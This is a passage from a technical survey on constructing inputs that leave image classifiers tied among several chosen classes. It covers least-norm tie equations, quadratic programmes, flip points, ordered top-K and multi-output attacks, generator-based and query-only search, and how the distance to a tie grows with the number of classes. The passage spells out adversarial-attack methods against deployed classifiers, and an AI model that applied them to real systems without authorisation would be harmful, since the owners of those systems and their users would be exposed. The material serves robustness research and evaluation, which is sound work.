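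Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) use this method in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* to attack classifiers of loan applications, network traffic and other records whose features must stay consistent with one another. Their success rates were 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points above the strongest baseline, and the method ran at least 45 times faster than the most efficient baseline. They sought wrong labels from two-class models rather than ties, but their method could take z_i − z_j = 0 directly because it already turns every inequality into an equality by adding a slack variable, which measures how far the inequality is from its limit.

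### Solving the tie equations

The direct approach starts by choosing one class in S as a reference. Let g be the list of its k − 1 logit gaps to the other classes in S, and let A be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of those gaps with respect to the input. If the network were linear, a change δ would turn the gaps into g + Aδ. An image has far more pixels than there are gaps, so many different changes make this zero. The shortest, in the L2 norm, is

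δ = −Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹g

as long as no row of A is a combination of the others. Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *JMA*, use the same formula to shift all of a network's outputs by chosen amounts.

In the example, g = (2, 2) and the rows of A are (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1). AAᵀ then has 2 on its diagonal and 1 elsewhere. Solving (AAᵀ)w = g gives w = (2/3, 2/3), so δ = −Aᵀw = (−4/3, 2/3, 2/3), with a norm of 1.63. The logits become 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 and −1. Each class in S has a probability of about 0.314, and 0.059 remains outside. One step is enough because the example is linear. For a real network, the program has to recompute the gaps and gradients and repeat:

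```
x = x0
repeat up to T times:
    g = logit gaps between the reference class and the rest of S
    if x passes the tie test: return x
    A = gradients of those gaps, one per row
    solve (A A^T) w = g
    x = x - s * A^T w        (s = 1, or less if the gaps grow)
    clip every pixel to the range 0 to 1
report that the search failed
```

The equations take little compute to solve. For a three-way tie, AAᵀ is a 2 by 2 matrix even if the image has 150,528 colour values, and most of the compute goes into finding one gradient per gap. The choice of reference class doesn't affect the step.

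With two classes, the formula reduces to −g·a/‖a‖², where a is the gradient of the single gap. DeepFool takes this step, as *Adversarial Examples* explains. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) adds that, in practice, DeepFool multiplies the final change by a factor such as 1.02 to make sure the label changes. A search for a tie must omit this factor.

Repeating the step leads to a tie, but not necessarily the one nearest the original image x0, because each step minimizes the distance from the current point rather than from x0. To aim for the nearest tie, the program can replace g in the equations with g + A(x0 − x) and move to x0 − Aᵀw, the point closest to x0 on the current linear approximation of the tie.

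Geometry can also help identify the nearest tie. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) looks for a perturbation that reaches the boundary at a right angle, and alternates DeepFool steps with a projection step to get closer to one. For k classes, the equivalent condition is that the total change is a linear combination of the rows of A. If a large part of the change lies outside the span of those rows, and no pixel has hit its limit, there is a closer tie nearby.

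Clipping a solution to the allowed pixel range can break the tie. If x1 can't go below −1 in the example, clipping gives (−1, 2/3, 2/3), which leaves a gap of 1/3. Solving again with x1 fixed at −1 gives (−1, 1, 1), an exact tie with a norm of 1.73. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) includes the pixel limits when it computes each step, whereas DeepFool ignores them and clips afterwards. The attack also pulls each step towards the original image, steps backwards after crossing a boundary, and restarts from random points. In the paper's comparisons, every addition to the DeepFool scheme improved the results. The attack looks for a change of label, but its handling of pixel limits and its pull towards the original would also apply to a search for a tie.

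### Keeping the other classes behind

The equations do not constrain the classes outside S, so one of them may end up with the highest logit. Suppose the fourth logit in the example is −1 − 2x1 instead of −1, so that lowering the first logit raises the fourth. The step (−4/3, 2/3, 2/3) still ties the first three logits at 0.67, but the fourth is now 1.67 and becomes the prediction. The fourth logit is still −1 at the starting point, so checking it there would not reveal the problem.

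Adding an inequality for each outside class turns the step into a quadratic programme, which is a problem with a squared objective and linear conditions:

minimise ‖δ‖²

subject to g + Aδ = 0,

z_r − z_c + (∇z_r − ∇z_c)·δ ≥ κ for every class c outside S,

and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1 for every pixel,

where r is the reference class and ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the input. With κ = 0.5, the altered example has the solution (−0.83, 1.17, 1.17). The first three logits are then 1.17 and the fourth is 0.67. The norm rises from 1.63 to 1.85.

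Most of the inequalities usually have no effect on the solution. A three-way tie among a thousand classes has 2 equations and 997 inequalities, but only a few outside classes are likely to come close. Solving with only the equations, then adding the inequality for any outside class that ends up too high and solving again, should save time. The inequalities can also guarantee a minimum probability mass in S. In the original example, keeping 95% of the probability in S requires κ = 1.85, which raises the norm only from 1.63 to 1.66.

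Interior-point methods handle the curved problem directly instead of solving a series of linear approximations. They add a barrier term to the objective that grows without bound as an inequality comes close to failing, then weaken it in stages so that the solution can approach the limits. The equations stay as equations. *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics* (2022) points out that standard solvers such as Ipopt and Knitro require functions with continuous derivatives. Many networks have kinks, as do the L1 and L-infinity norms. The paper instead uses PyGRANSO, a solver that tolerates kinks and runs on graphics processors. According to *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), PyGRANSO decides when to stop based on how far the conditions are violated and how close the point is to one where no small move helps. The limit on violations corresponds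 directly to the tolerance τ.

### Exact ties between two classes

The most similar published problem to the nearest-tie problem involves a tie between only two classes. In *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) define a flip point between classes i and j as an input where the two score equally and every other class scores lower. They recommend an interior-point method for finding the flip point closest to a given input.

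If the direct search fails, they use a homotopy method, which starts from an easier problem and gradually changes it into the real one. The method makes the smallest change to the last layer's biases (the constants added to the logits) that turns the original input into a flip point. It also rescales the network's activation functions to keep the gradients from becoming too large or too small. It then restores the original network in one to ten stages and solves for the closest flip point at each stage, starting from the previous solution.

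This procedure would extend easily to larger ties. In the four-logit example, changing the biases by (−4/3, 2/3, 2/3, 0) makes x = 0 a three-way tie. If the program then undoes a quarter of that change at a time, the solution moves to (−1/3, 1/6, 1/6), then (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3), and so on until it reaches the answer. For k classes, the solver needs k − 1 equations instead of one, and the rest of the procedure stays the same.

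Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tested the method on handwritten digits, using networks that took 100 wavelet coefficients, a compressed description of the image, instead of pixels. Finding a closest flip point took less than a second on a 2017 laptop. One network labelled a picture of an 8 as a 3 with 98% confidence. The picture was 0.16 away from a tie between 3 and 8, 0.56 from a tie between 3 and 5, and 2.16 from a tie between 3 and 4. If those distances are right, no three-way tie of 3, 5 and 8 can be closer than 0.56, because it would also be a tie between 3 and 5.

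In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) trained a network to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10 and compared algorithms from three optimisation packages with their own homotopy method. The algorithms almost always converged to the same point, though for fewer than 5% of images the interior-point algorithms found a closer one. Because the problem isn't convex, this agreement doesn't prove that the points were the closest possible, but it is encouraging.

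The paper's results suggest that a single step based on a linear approximation will often fall short of the boundary. Estimating the distance from the gradient alone gave about half the true distance for images within 0.01 of the boundary, and sometimes a twentieth or less for images further away. Following the gradient's direction until the label changed worked much better, giving 1.06 times the true distance on average, although for 7% of the data the line left the range of valid images first. However, a search along a line can find a two-way tie but will generally miss a three-way one, because two gaps rarely reach zero at the same place. A solver for three or more classes has to recompute the gradients instead.

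They also compared flip points with the usual approach of minimising a loss within a budget. For one image and an L2 budget of 0.5, the loss search ended 0.494 from the image, although the boundary was only 0.178 away. The search used nearly the whole budget because the loss for the wrong label keeps falling beyond the boundary. Another image was 2.14 from its closest flip point, so no search with that budget could have succeeded. The network was small and smooth, with 84% accuracy, and the exact numbers may not carry over to larger models.

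### Controlling the order of many classes

Ordered top-K attacks control far more classes at once. In *Learning Ordered Top-k Adversarial Attacks via Adversarial Distillation*, Zhang and Wu build their target distribution by giving the first target class a logit of 10, each later target 0.3 less than the one before, and all other classes low logits. With ten targets, the first is meant to be about 15 times as probable as the last. Setting the decrement to zero would make the targets equally probable, as a tie requires.

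How well it works depends heavily on the computing effort. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, attacks with randomly chosen targets gave these averages:

| Number of targets | Success, 9×30 steps | L2 norm, 9×30 | Success, 9×1000 steps | L2 norm, 9×1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.70 | 100% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 99.5% | 1.94 | 100% | 0.70 |
| 5 | 80.7% | 5.13 | 100% | 1.35 |
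| 10 | 0.16% | 8.18 | 98.4% | 3.45 |

With five targets, the longer search found changes about a quarter as large. A reported norm is therefore an upper limit on the distance, and a short search can make a set of classes look much harder to reach than it is. The choice of targets also mattered. With 9×30 steps, the attack succeeded 99.9% of the time when the five targets were the wrong classes that scored highest on the original image, and 68.6% of the time when they were the ones that scored lowest.

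*QuadAttack* (2023) drops the target distribution and states the required order as inequalities between logits. Most classifiers end with a linear layer, which computes the logits from a list of numbers called the feature vector. At each step, the method solves a quadratic programme to find the feature vector closest to the current one that would produce the required order. It then takes a gradient step on the image to bring its features closer to that vector, with a penalty on the size of the change to the image. The inequalities are linear in the features, so the quadratic programme involves no approximation.

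The researchers tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with five random sets of targets for each. The table gives the average success rate and L2 norm after 60 steps with one penalty weight. ViT-B and DeiT-S are transformers, and the other two are convolutional networks.

| Network | K = 10 | K = 15 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.8%, norm 5.06 | 94.0%, norm 6.44 | 25.5%, norm 7.74 |
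| DenseNet-121 | 99.6%, norm 4.63 | 98.5%, norm 6.18 | 91.8%, norm 7.80 |
| ViT-B | 84.8%, norm 5.08 | 70.6%, norm 6.28 | 59.6%, norm 8.65 |
| DeiT-S | 97.8%, norm 3.76 | 93.1%, norm 5.55 | 75.0%, norm 7.04 |

Success falls and the norm rises with K on every network, but the size of the effect varies, with a sharp drop in success on ResNet-50 between K = 15 and K = 20. Given the same 60 steps, Zhang and Wu's method succeeded on only 10% of the ResNet-50 attacks with ten targets. Here too, extra computation made the changes smaller. Trying nine penalty weights cut the norm for ten targets on ResNet-50 from 5.06 to 1.94. However, the quadratic programme slows the method. On ResNet-50 the method completed 2.5 steps per second, compared with 32 for Zhang and Wu's, and on ViT-B it was four times slower than theirs.

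*QuadAttack* would need different conditions to produce a tie. It requires each target class to lead the next by at least 0.2, because a margin of zero would put the feature vector on a boundary. With K = 10 and every gap at that minimum, the first class is still about six times as probable as the tenth. Replacing the inequalities among the targets with equations would remove the gaps, and the solver already accepts equations, although the attack doesn't use them. The margin between the targets and all other classes should stay. One result suggests that this change is feasible. When the targets were very different from the classes originally predicted, the attack often produced the right order with no substantial margin between targets, which is already close to a tie.

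A solution in feature space still doesn't establish that an image with the tie exists. The nearest suitable feature vector may be hard to reach by changing pixels, or no image may produce it at all.

### Moving many outputs at once

JMA, the 2025 method of Tondi and colleagues, measures the effort in pixels instead. Let J be the matrix of gradients of all the outputs. For an output change d, the least-norm formula gives an image change whose squared length is dᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d. JMA picks the d that minimizes this length while putting the output in the target region. This accounts for the fact that two outputs equally far from the current one can need very different changes to the image.

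JMA converts the problem into one with a single unknown, nonnegative multiplier per inequality and solves it with a standard method. If the full step fails to reach the target, JMA takes only a short step in that direction, recomputes the gradients and tries again. Once it succeeds, it uses a binary search to shrink the last step as much as possible while keeping the target label.

The tests of JMA used 200 images per task. Its advantage was greatest where the attack had to control many outputs together. On a traffic-sign classifier that represents each class by a pattern of output values, JMA succeeded on 98% of the images with about 29 updates on average, while the best competing method reached 93% and needed 1,089. Other tests used networks that separately predict whether each of 20 kinds of object appears in a photograph. JMA reversed 10 of the 20 predictions almost 90% of the time on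 InceptionV3, an older network, and every time on ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and a classifier built on the image–text model CLIP. It reversed all 20 on InceptionV3 26% of the time. On two datasets with 80 and 81 labels, JMA reversed 10 chosen labels in every image.

This is good evidence that repeated linear steps can steer many outputs of current kinds of network, although all of those goals were sets of inequalities. In an ordinary classifier, JMA would typically finish near a tie between the target and one rival. For a chosen tie, the conditions within S must become equations, with multipliers free to take either sign. The final binary search must also be removed, because shrinking the change moves all the gaps at once and would undo a three-way tie. More steps of the tie solver, aimed at the point nearest x0, can replace the search.

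### Weak gradients and redundant equations

Both approaches fail when the gradients carry too little information. Softmax flattens probability gaps, as noted earlier, which can make a tie solver overshoot drastically. For two classes whose logit gap d changes in proportion to the input, solving for equal logits changes the gap by exactly d, which closes it. Linearising p_1 = p_2 instead gives a change of sinh(d) = (exp(d) − exp(−d))/2, which is 3.6 for d = 2 and about 240 million for d = 20. Above a gap of roughly 2.2, where the leading class has 90% of the probability, each full step leaves the classes further apart.

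Using logits doesn't help if they barely change when the pixels do. The homotopy method addresses this by rescaling inside the network, at least for the smooth activation function Yousefzadeh and O'Leary used. Moving away from the starting point may also work. Tondi and colleagues found that when the full step failed, a fairly large partial step was often better than a tiny one, because it could reach an area where the network behaved more linearly.

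AAᵀ causes problems when two gaps respond to the pixels in almost the same way. Suppose cat leads dog by 1 and fox by 0.9, and the gradients of these gaps are (1, 0) and (1, 0.01). Moving the first coordinate by −1 ties cat with dog but leaves fox ahead by 0.1. Only the second coordinate changes fox's score relative to dog's, and its effect is very weak, so the exact solution is (−1, 10). Closing the last 0.1 takes ten times as much change as closing the first gap, and a linear approximation is unlikely to hold over that distance. If the gradients were identical, AAᵀ would have no inverse. Tondi and colleagues had a similar problem with their own matrix. It had full rank, meaning that no row was a combination of the others, when the attack needed few iterations, but in longer runs it occasionally lost full rank and the attack failed.

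A common remedy is damping, which adds a small number μ to the diagonal of AAᵀ before solving. With μ = 0.01, the step in this example becomes (−0.95, 0.05). It is about a tenth as long as the exact solution and leaves gaps of about 0.05 and −0.05. At a tolerance of 0.1, this counts as a three-way tie between cat, dog and fox, because the two gaps differ by 0.1 and so no class is more than about 10% more probable than another. A stricter tolerance would require the long step again, and a different third class may then be a better choice.

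## Searching with a generator or with queries alone

The solvers described so far need the classifier's gradients and change pixels directly. Many systems return only scores or labels, but repeated queries can take the place of gradients. Small pixel changes also rarely produce a picture that looks like something between two classes. A generator, a neural network that produces images, helps by restricting the search to pictures that resemble its training data. Some methods combine a generator with queries.

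### Mixing images inside a generator

A generator turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. Nearby vectors usually give similar images, so a program can search over latent vectors instead of colour values. Weissl and colleagues' tool, Mimicry, uses the generator StyleGAN, which first converts a random latent vector into a second one made of several layers. In StyleGAN2, the first three layers control coarse features such as shape and perspective, the next four control textures and finer structure, and the rest mostly control colour.

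The user names a starting class, and the generator draws an image of it. If the classifier disagrees about the class, Mimicry discards the image and draws another. The classifier's second most probable class becomes the target, and the generator supplies a latent vector for that class too. Mimicry then blends the two vectors layer by layer:

new layer l = κ_l × (original layer l) + (1 − κ_l) × (target layer l)

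Each layer has its own weight κ_l, so a car can take on the shape of a truck and keep its own colour. An evolutionary optimiser called AGE-MOEA-2 looks for good weights by scoring a population of candidates and building new candidates from the better ones. It needs the classifier's probabilities but no gradients. One of its two objectives rewards weights that differ from those already tried, which makes the search less likely to get stuck. The other, the confidence balance, measures how far the output is from a tie:

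B = Σ |p_1 − p_j| / [(k − 1)(p_1 + Σ p_j)],

where p_1 is the probability of the original class and the sums run over the other k − 1 classes in S. Weissl and colleagues describe this as rewarding both similar probabilities and a large combined probability. But B is divided by the subset mass m, so, like the entropy of q, it ignores m, and a 10/10 tie gets the same perfect score of zero as a 50/50 tie. This probably did little harm in the experiments, since the target was always a highly ranked class.

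The formula has another problem with larger sets of classes. If the original class's probability drops to zero, B equals 1/(k − 1) however the total is split among the other classes. This is 0.5 for three classes but 0.11 for ten, so in a ten-class search, losing the original class could look like a near-tie. The cross-entropy to equal probabilities avoids both problems, and an evolutionary optimiser can use it just as easily.

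If a different class starts to look closer during a search, Mimicry switches to the boundary with that class. This helps it escape dead ends, but it means the user can't control S. The experiments covered only pairs, but the paper's definition of a boundary allows larger sets, so someone who wanted an input tied between cat, dog and fox could hold the set fixed and blend three latent vectors.

Weissl and colleagues ran Mimicry on five datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10, and ten ImageNet classes at 128 by 128 pixels. The classifier was always a WideResNet-50-2, a convolutional network. Each tool produced 100 images per dataset and could use up to 15,000 predictions for each image. The comparison included two older tools, Sinvad and DeepJanus. Sinvad adds noise to the latent vectors of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a simpler type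 of generator that tends to produce blurry images. DeepJanus represents each picture as drawn lines and moves their control points, which isn't feasible for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

On every dataset, Mimicry's images brought the classifier's output closer to an even two-class split than the other two tools' images did, although its advantage over Sinvad on MNIST was not statistically significant. The measure was the distance between the output and the vector with one half on each of the two classes, so it penalises probability on other classes. This distance doesn't show how much the image would have to change to reach the boundary.

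The table shows how often the original class was no longer among the top two, and how often human raters could recognise any of the dataset's classes in the image. About 20 people rated the images for each dataset.

| Dataset | Original class lost: Mimicry | Sinvad | DeepJanus | Recognisable: Mimicry | Sinvad | DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 1% | 2% | 97% | 79% | 83% |
| FashionMNIST | 0% | 5% | 13% | 94% | 76% | 82% |
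| SVHN | 1% | 23% | 28% | 87% | 67% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 30% | – | 80% | 59% | – |
| ImageNet | 7% | 59% | – | 71% | 71% | – |

Mimicry preserved the original class far better on the harder datasets, but its images became less recognisable there. On ImageNet it had no real advantage in recognisability, and raters picked one of the two intended classes only 25% of the time, compared with 88% on MNIST. Mimicry was also slower, taking about 80 seconds per 15,000 predictions on the four small-image datasets and 413 seconds on ImageNet, while Sinvad needed 3 to 8 seconds.

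### Sampling images with chosen probabilities

Bayes-TrEx, the method of Booth and colleagues, draws many images that are both plausible and close to a target probability vector t. Plausibility comes from a generator whose latent vector z follows a standard normal distribution. In its general form, the method samples z with a probability proportional to exp(−E), where

E = ½‖z‖² + Σ (p_i − t_i)² / (2σ²).

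The first term favours typical images and the second favours outputs near the target. With the paper's tolerance of σ = 0.05, an output that misses two of its targets by 0.1 each adds 4 to E, and so does moving z from the centre to a distance of 2.8. In the five-dimensional latent space that Booth and colleagues used for digits, roughly one random vector in six lies further out, so the method can produce somewhat unusual images to get a closer match.

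The sampler is a Markov chain, a guided random walk that spends most of its time where E is small. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, it follows gradients through both the classifier and the generator, so this version requires white-box access. The researchers also tested the method on CLEVR, a collection of rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. The rendering program has no usable gradients, so the sampler instead proposes random changes to the scene and accepts or rejects them based on the classifier's output.

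The target can also be an uneven split. When Booth and colleagues asked for 60% on the digit 8 and 40% on 9, the samples averaged 58% and 37%. For even splits between two classes, the method found examples for 38 of the 45 pairs on MNIST and 28 of 45 on FashionMNIST. One of the MNIST failures was 0 against 7, which Booth and colleagues attribute to how different the digits look. Among the 10,000 MNIST test images, only 12 had two classes between 40% and 60%, and they covered 10 pairs.

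Booth and colleagues also searched for images that tie all ten digits by requiring the highest and lowest probabilities to be equal. The sampler found images with a probability of around 10% for every class, but they were very blurry and hardly looked like digits. An exact ten-way tie imposes nine equations on a latent vector with five coordinates, so the search depends on the tolerance. A generator with more latent coordinates might give better ties, but Booth and colleagues note that their sampler is limited to low-dimensional latent spaces.

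On CLEVR, the method found no ambiguous scenes. The classifier was only about 60% accurate, so the researchers suspect that it was overconfident, giving high probabilities even when it was wrong. That is plausible, but the walk may also have missed a narrow ambiguous region, since it took only 500 steps and used no gradients.

The 2,000 steps for each MNIST target took about 39 minutes on a graphics card from 2016. Once the walk has settled, though, one run produces many examples, whereas a Mimicry run produces a single image.

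### Ties that a generator can't draw

Both tools can find only inputs that their generator can produce. If every tie between 0 and 7 lies outside the generator's range, the search will fail even though the ties exist. The choice of generator matters. The digit results above came from a VAE, and the same method rarely found ties when it used a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose digits are sharper and more realistic.

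Booth and colleagues considered two explanations: the GAN might make sampling difficult, or sharp digits might rarely produce ties between classes. To test these, they trained a classifier to split its probability evenly between each digit and the next one, so that every 0 was a tie between 0 and 1. Sampling through the same GAN then succeeded for all ten pairs, so they concluded that the second explanation was correct. The test shows that the GAN doesn't make sampling impossible, but it made ties very common, which leaves open whether the sampler would find them if they were rare. A better control would be a classifier trained to produce ties on only a few kinds of image.

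The objection therefore limits only what a failed search can prove. A successful search remains valid because the classifier's output depends on the finished image, not on how it was made. After a failed search, one can try a different generator or, with white-box access, search the pixels directly. If the pixel search finds a tie, the generator search missed it.

How much a generator's limited range matters depends on the purpose of the search. Booth and colleagues want to know how a classifier behaves on realistic inputs, so excluding unrealistic images is an advantage for them. They argue that ties made by perturbing an arbitrary image reveal little about this behavior because such images almost never occur. An attacker has no reason to stay within the generator's range, so a security test that relies on a generator can miss the ties that matter most.

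Neither tool keeps the result close to a particular photograph. Mimicry is designed without a limit on how much the image can change, and Bayes-TrEx has no original image. To apply a perturbation budget, someone would first have to find a latent vector that reproduces the photograph, and any error in that reproduction would use up part of the budget.

### Estimating a boundary from scores

Suppose a classifier gives an image 60% for cat, 30% for dog and 8% for fox. If it returns these scores, the logarithms of their ratios are the exact logit gaps, 0.69 between cat and dog and 2.01 between cat and fox. One query gives every gap, and a second query on a slightly changed image shows how the change affects each gap. If the classifier returns only labels, both queries return "cat", and fox doesn't show up until a query on a nearby image returns "fox".

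*GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses scores to make K chosen wrong classes the classifier's top K, in any order. It first adds small random patterns to the image and measures how the target classes' probabilities change. It then estimates a gradient by averaging the patterns, with more weight on those that helped most. The attack moves along this gradient until the target classes are the top K, then searches back towards the original image for the boundary of the region where they remain so. At the boundary, it uses new random patterns to estimate the perpendicular direction, then follows a semicircular path to a boundary point closer to the original. It repeats this estimate and move until it runs out of queries.

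Restricting the random patterns to smooth, low-frequency ones makes the estimates more efficient. On a 224 by 224 image, this reduces the number of independent values from 150,528 to 9,408. After 4,000 queries with two target classes, the median L2 norm was 9.3 with the restriction and 15.8 without it.

With several targets, the weighting of the patterns becomes important. Reza and colleagues give an example with three target classes, whose probabilities are 0.12, 0.13 and 0.10. One pattern raises all three by 0.01, and another changes them to 0.11, 0.12 and 0.11. Both raise the lowest probability, but the attack gives the first pattern nine times as much weight because it helps all three classes. For someone seeking a tie, the second pattern is better in one respect, because it evens out q, reducing the spread from 0.03 to 0.01, while the first increases m but leaves the spread unchanged.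 A search for ties would therefore need a different weighting.

The attack follows the boundary where the weakest target class is as probable as the strongest outside class, so this boundary isn't a K-way tie either. With three targets, their probabilities there could be 50%, 20% and 10%, with an outside class also at 10%.

The table gives results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with the top K classes of another photograph as targets. The second column shows how many queries the attack needed to reach its first boundary point, measured on 100 images. The last two columns come from 1,000 image pairs, and an attack counted as successful if the L2 norm ended below 4.

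| K | Median queries to first boundary point | Success with 10,000 queries | Success with 40,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,803 | 71.6% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 2,751 | 45.1% | 92.0% |
| 3 | 3,896 | 27.3% | 78.8% |
| 4 | 4,640 | 15.0% | 63.4% |

Reza and colleagues adapted Square Attack, a leading method that tries random square patches, to several targets. With 40,000 queries, it succeeded on only 19.7% of the images for K = 4. The targets in these tests were classes that the network already ranked together on a real photograph, so arbitrary combinations may well need more queries.

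Using a classifier's scores doesn't always help. Reza and colleagues compared several ways of estimating the direction at the boundary, including one that used only a yes-or-no check of whether the target classes were the top K. Every method that used probabilities beat the yes-or-no version when there was a single target. With more targets, adding up the changes in the target probabilities did worse than the yes-or-no version, probably because a large gain for one class can hide a loss that pushes another out of the top K. The same could happen in a search for a tie, so the search should track each class's gap separately.

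Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, made these attacks much harder. With four targets, 40,000 queries and an L2 limit of 8, the attack succeeded on 32% and 25% of images for two adversarially trained networks, compared with 80% to 93% for three networks trained with altered image styles or other data augmentation. Reza and colleagues also suggest restricting queries around decision boundaries as a defence, but they didn't test this. All the networks are convolutional designs from before 2020, so the figures may not apply to current models.

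### Following entropy without gradients

A simpler approach is to try random changes and keep whichever makes the classifier least certain. DeRidder (2022), in *Attacking Neural Networks with High Entropy Input Sampling*, does this in 100 steps. Each step creates ten noisy versions of the current image, then draws samples around each version by adding more noise and measures the entropy of the classifier's predictions on them. The version with the highest entropy becomes the new current image, unless the old one scores higher. If each version had 10 samples, the search would take roughly 10,000 queries.

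DeRidder classifies the method as one that needs only labels, but the printed algorithm calculates entropy from the model's predicted class distribution, and the reported outputs are ordinary confidence scores. A version that used only labels could count the labels the model gives to noisy copies of an image. If 100 copies came back as 34 cats, 33 dogs and 33 foxes, the image would probably be near a place where the three classes meet. That would be a useful addition to the label-only setting, but with 100 copies, the estimate of a true share of one third has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The counts also describe the area covered by the noise, not the image itself.

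The attack reduced the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 network from 91% to 11%. It could change each colour value by up to 0.2, more than six times the common limit of 8/255. Networks with one of three defences, including adversarial training, kept roughly 20% to 36% accuracy at the same limit. The images also fooled other networks, although some of that effect may come from the amount of noise alone. On ImageNet pictures, the noise was plainly visible at a limit of 0.4.

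The attack can lower accuracy without finding ties. After the attack, the classifier rated one airplane image 83% bird, 6% airplane and 5% ship, and one horse image 76% cat and 18% frog. Entropy rose quickly for about 30 steps and then levelled off, often with cat and frog as the most probable classes regardless of the original class. The user can't choose which classes share the probability, as with any search that maximises the entropy of the whole output.

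### Choosing a method

| Method | Access needed | Cost in the experiments | Realism | Control over S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicry | Probabilities, and data to train a generator | Up to 15,000 predictions per image | Recognisable in 71% to 97% of ratings | The user picks the original class and the search picks the other |
| Bayes-TrEx | Probabilities and a generator or renderer; also gradients for the digit and clothing images | 2,000 sampling steps per target, about 39 minutes on MNIST | Depends on the generator; most ties came from the blurrier one | Any classes and any split, if the sampler can reach them |
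| GSBA^K | Probabilities | 10,000 to 40,000 queries for most targeted attacks | The original photograph with added noise | Any set of wrong classes, but not how evenly they share the probability |
| High Entropy Input Sampling | Probabilities as printed; labels in principle | About 1,000 queries times the samples per version | Visible noise at the larger limits | None |

For a tie among three or more chosen classes, Bayes-TrEx has the most suitable target, and Mimicry's optimiser can work without gradients. Combining them looks feasible. The generator would blend one latent vector from each class in S, and the optimiser would minimise the cross-entropy to equal probabilities. If the image has to stay close to a given photograph, the query method of Reza and colleagues is a better starting point, but its top-K condition would have to be replaced with one on the gaps within S.

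## How the number and choice of classes change the problem

The methods above all take the target subset S as given, but the choice of S strongly affects how hard the search is. A larger S imposes more conditions on the image. Subsets of the same size can also differ greatly in difficulty, because some classes lie much further from a given image than others.

### Counting equations

Each independent equation removes one dimension from the set of images that satisfy it. A tie among k classes needs k − 1 equations, so if an image has d colour values, the tied images form a set of d − (k − 1) dimensions, and k − 1 is called the set's codimension. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so a tie among all ten classes still leaves 3,063 dimensions. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, a tie among a thousand classes would remove 999 of the 150,528 dimensions. A search over pixels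 therefore almost always has enough dimensions for a tie, but a search over a generator's five latent coordinates may not.

The classes outside S add inequalities to these equations. Their effect is easiest to see in networks of rectified linear units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) explains that such a network splits the input space into regions where every logit is a linear function. Within one region, the images assigned to class i form a polyhedron, a flat-sided shape defined by the inequalities z_i ≥ z_j. A k-way tie occurs where k of these polyhedra touch.

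Several classes tie for the top prediction when their logits are equal and no other logit is higher. The second condition can rule out a tie even when many inputs meet the first. Suppose an image has three colour values between 0 and 1, and the four logits are x1, x2, x3 and 2. The first three logits are equal whenever the three colour values are equal, but the fourth class always wins because no colour value exceeds 1. In a large input space, counting the equations that a tie must satisfy can make one plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that a tie exists or give the distance to it.

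### How the distance grows with k

To estimate the distance, suppose that the original class leads each of the other k − 1 classes in S by the same logit gap D, and that the logits are linear over that distance. The estimate then depends on the directions of the gradients.

In the first case, the logit gradients all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so the image can change in a way that moves one logit and leaves the others alone. Let the leading logit be D and the others 0. The cheapest value for them to meet at is their average, D/k. The leader falls by D(k − 1)/k and each of the others rises by D/k, so

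distance² = D²(k − 1)²/k² + (k − 1)D²/k² = D²(k − 1)/k

distance = D √((k − 1)/k).

This is 0.71D for two classes, 0.82D for three and 0.95D for ten, and it never exceeds D. Extra classes add little because lowering the highest class score closes its gap with all the others at once.

In the second case, the gradients of the gaps have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so closing one gap leaves the others unchanged. Closing each gap takes a change of length D in its own direction. By Pythagoras, the total change has length D √(k − 1), which is D for two classes, 1.41D for three and 3D for ten.

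The two formulas differ even at k = 2, but only because of the units. In the first case, a gap's gradient combines two unit gradients and has length √2, so the gap closes faster than in the second. To compare the cases more fairly, let ρ be the distance to the tie between the leader and any one other class. A ten-way tie is then 1.34ρ away in the first case and 3ρ away in the second.

Both are special cases of one formula. Suppose every gap gradient has length a, so that ρ = D/a, and every pair of them has cosine c, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. In the tie equations (AAᵀ)w = g, the matrix AAᵀ has a² on its diagonal and ca² elsewhere, and all entries of w are equal. Solving gives

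distance = ρ √((k − 1) / (1 + (k − 2)c)).

The first case has c = 1/2 and the second has c = 0. If c is close to 1, all the boundaries nearly coincide and the distance stays close to ρ. If c is negative, the distance grows faster than in either case, and it becomes infinite at c = −1/(k − 2). For three classes, that means c = −1, where the gap gradients point in opposite directions, as in the thin slab described earlier, with class B on one side of A and C on the other.

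The gradient of the leading logit has the most influence on c because it appears in every gap. If the logit gradients are at right angles to each other, with length a₁ for the leader and a₂ for each of the others, then c = a₁²/(a₁² + a₂²). When the leader's gradient is three times as long as the others, c is 0.9 and a ten-way tie is only 1.05ρ away. When it is a third as long, c is 0.1 and the distance is 2.24ρ. A large tie therefore takes little extra perturbation when a small change to the image sharply lowers the leading logit, but much more when each rival has to be raised separately. Anyone with white-box access can compute the cosines before starting a search.

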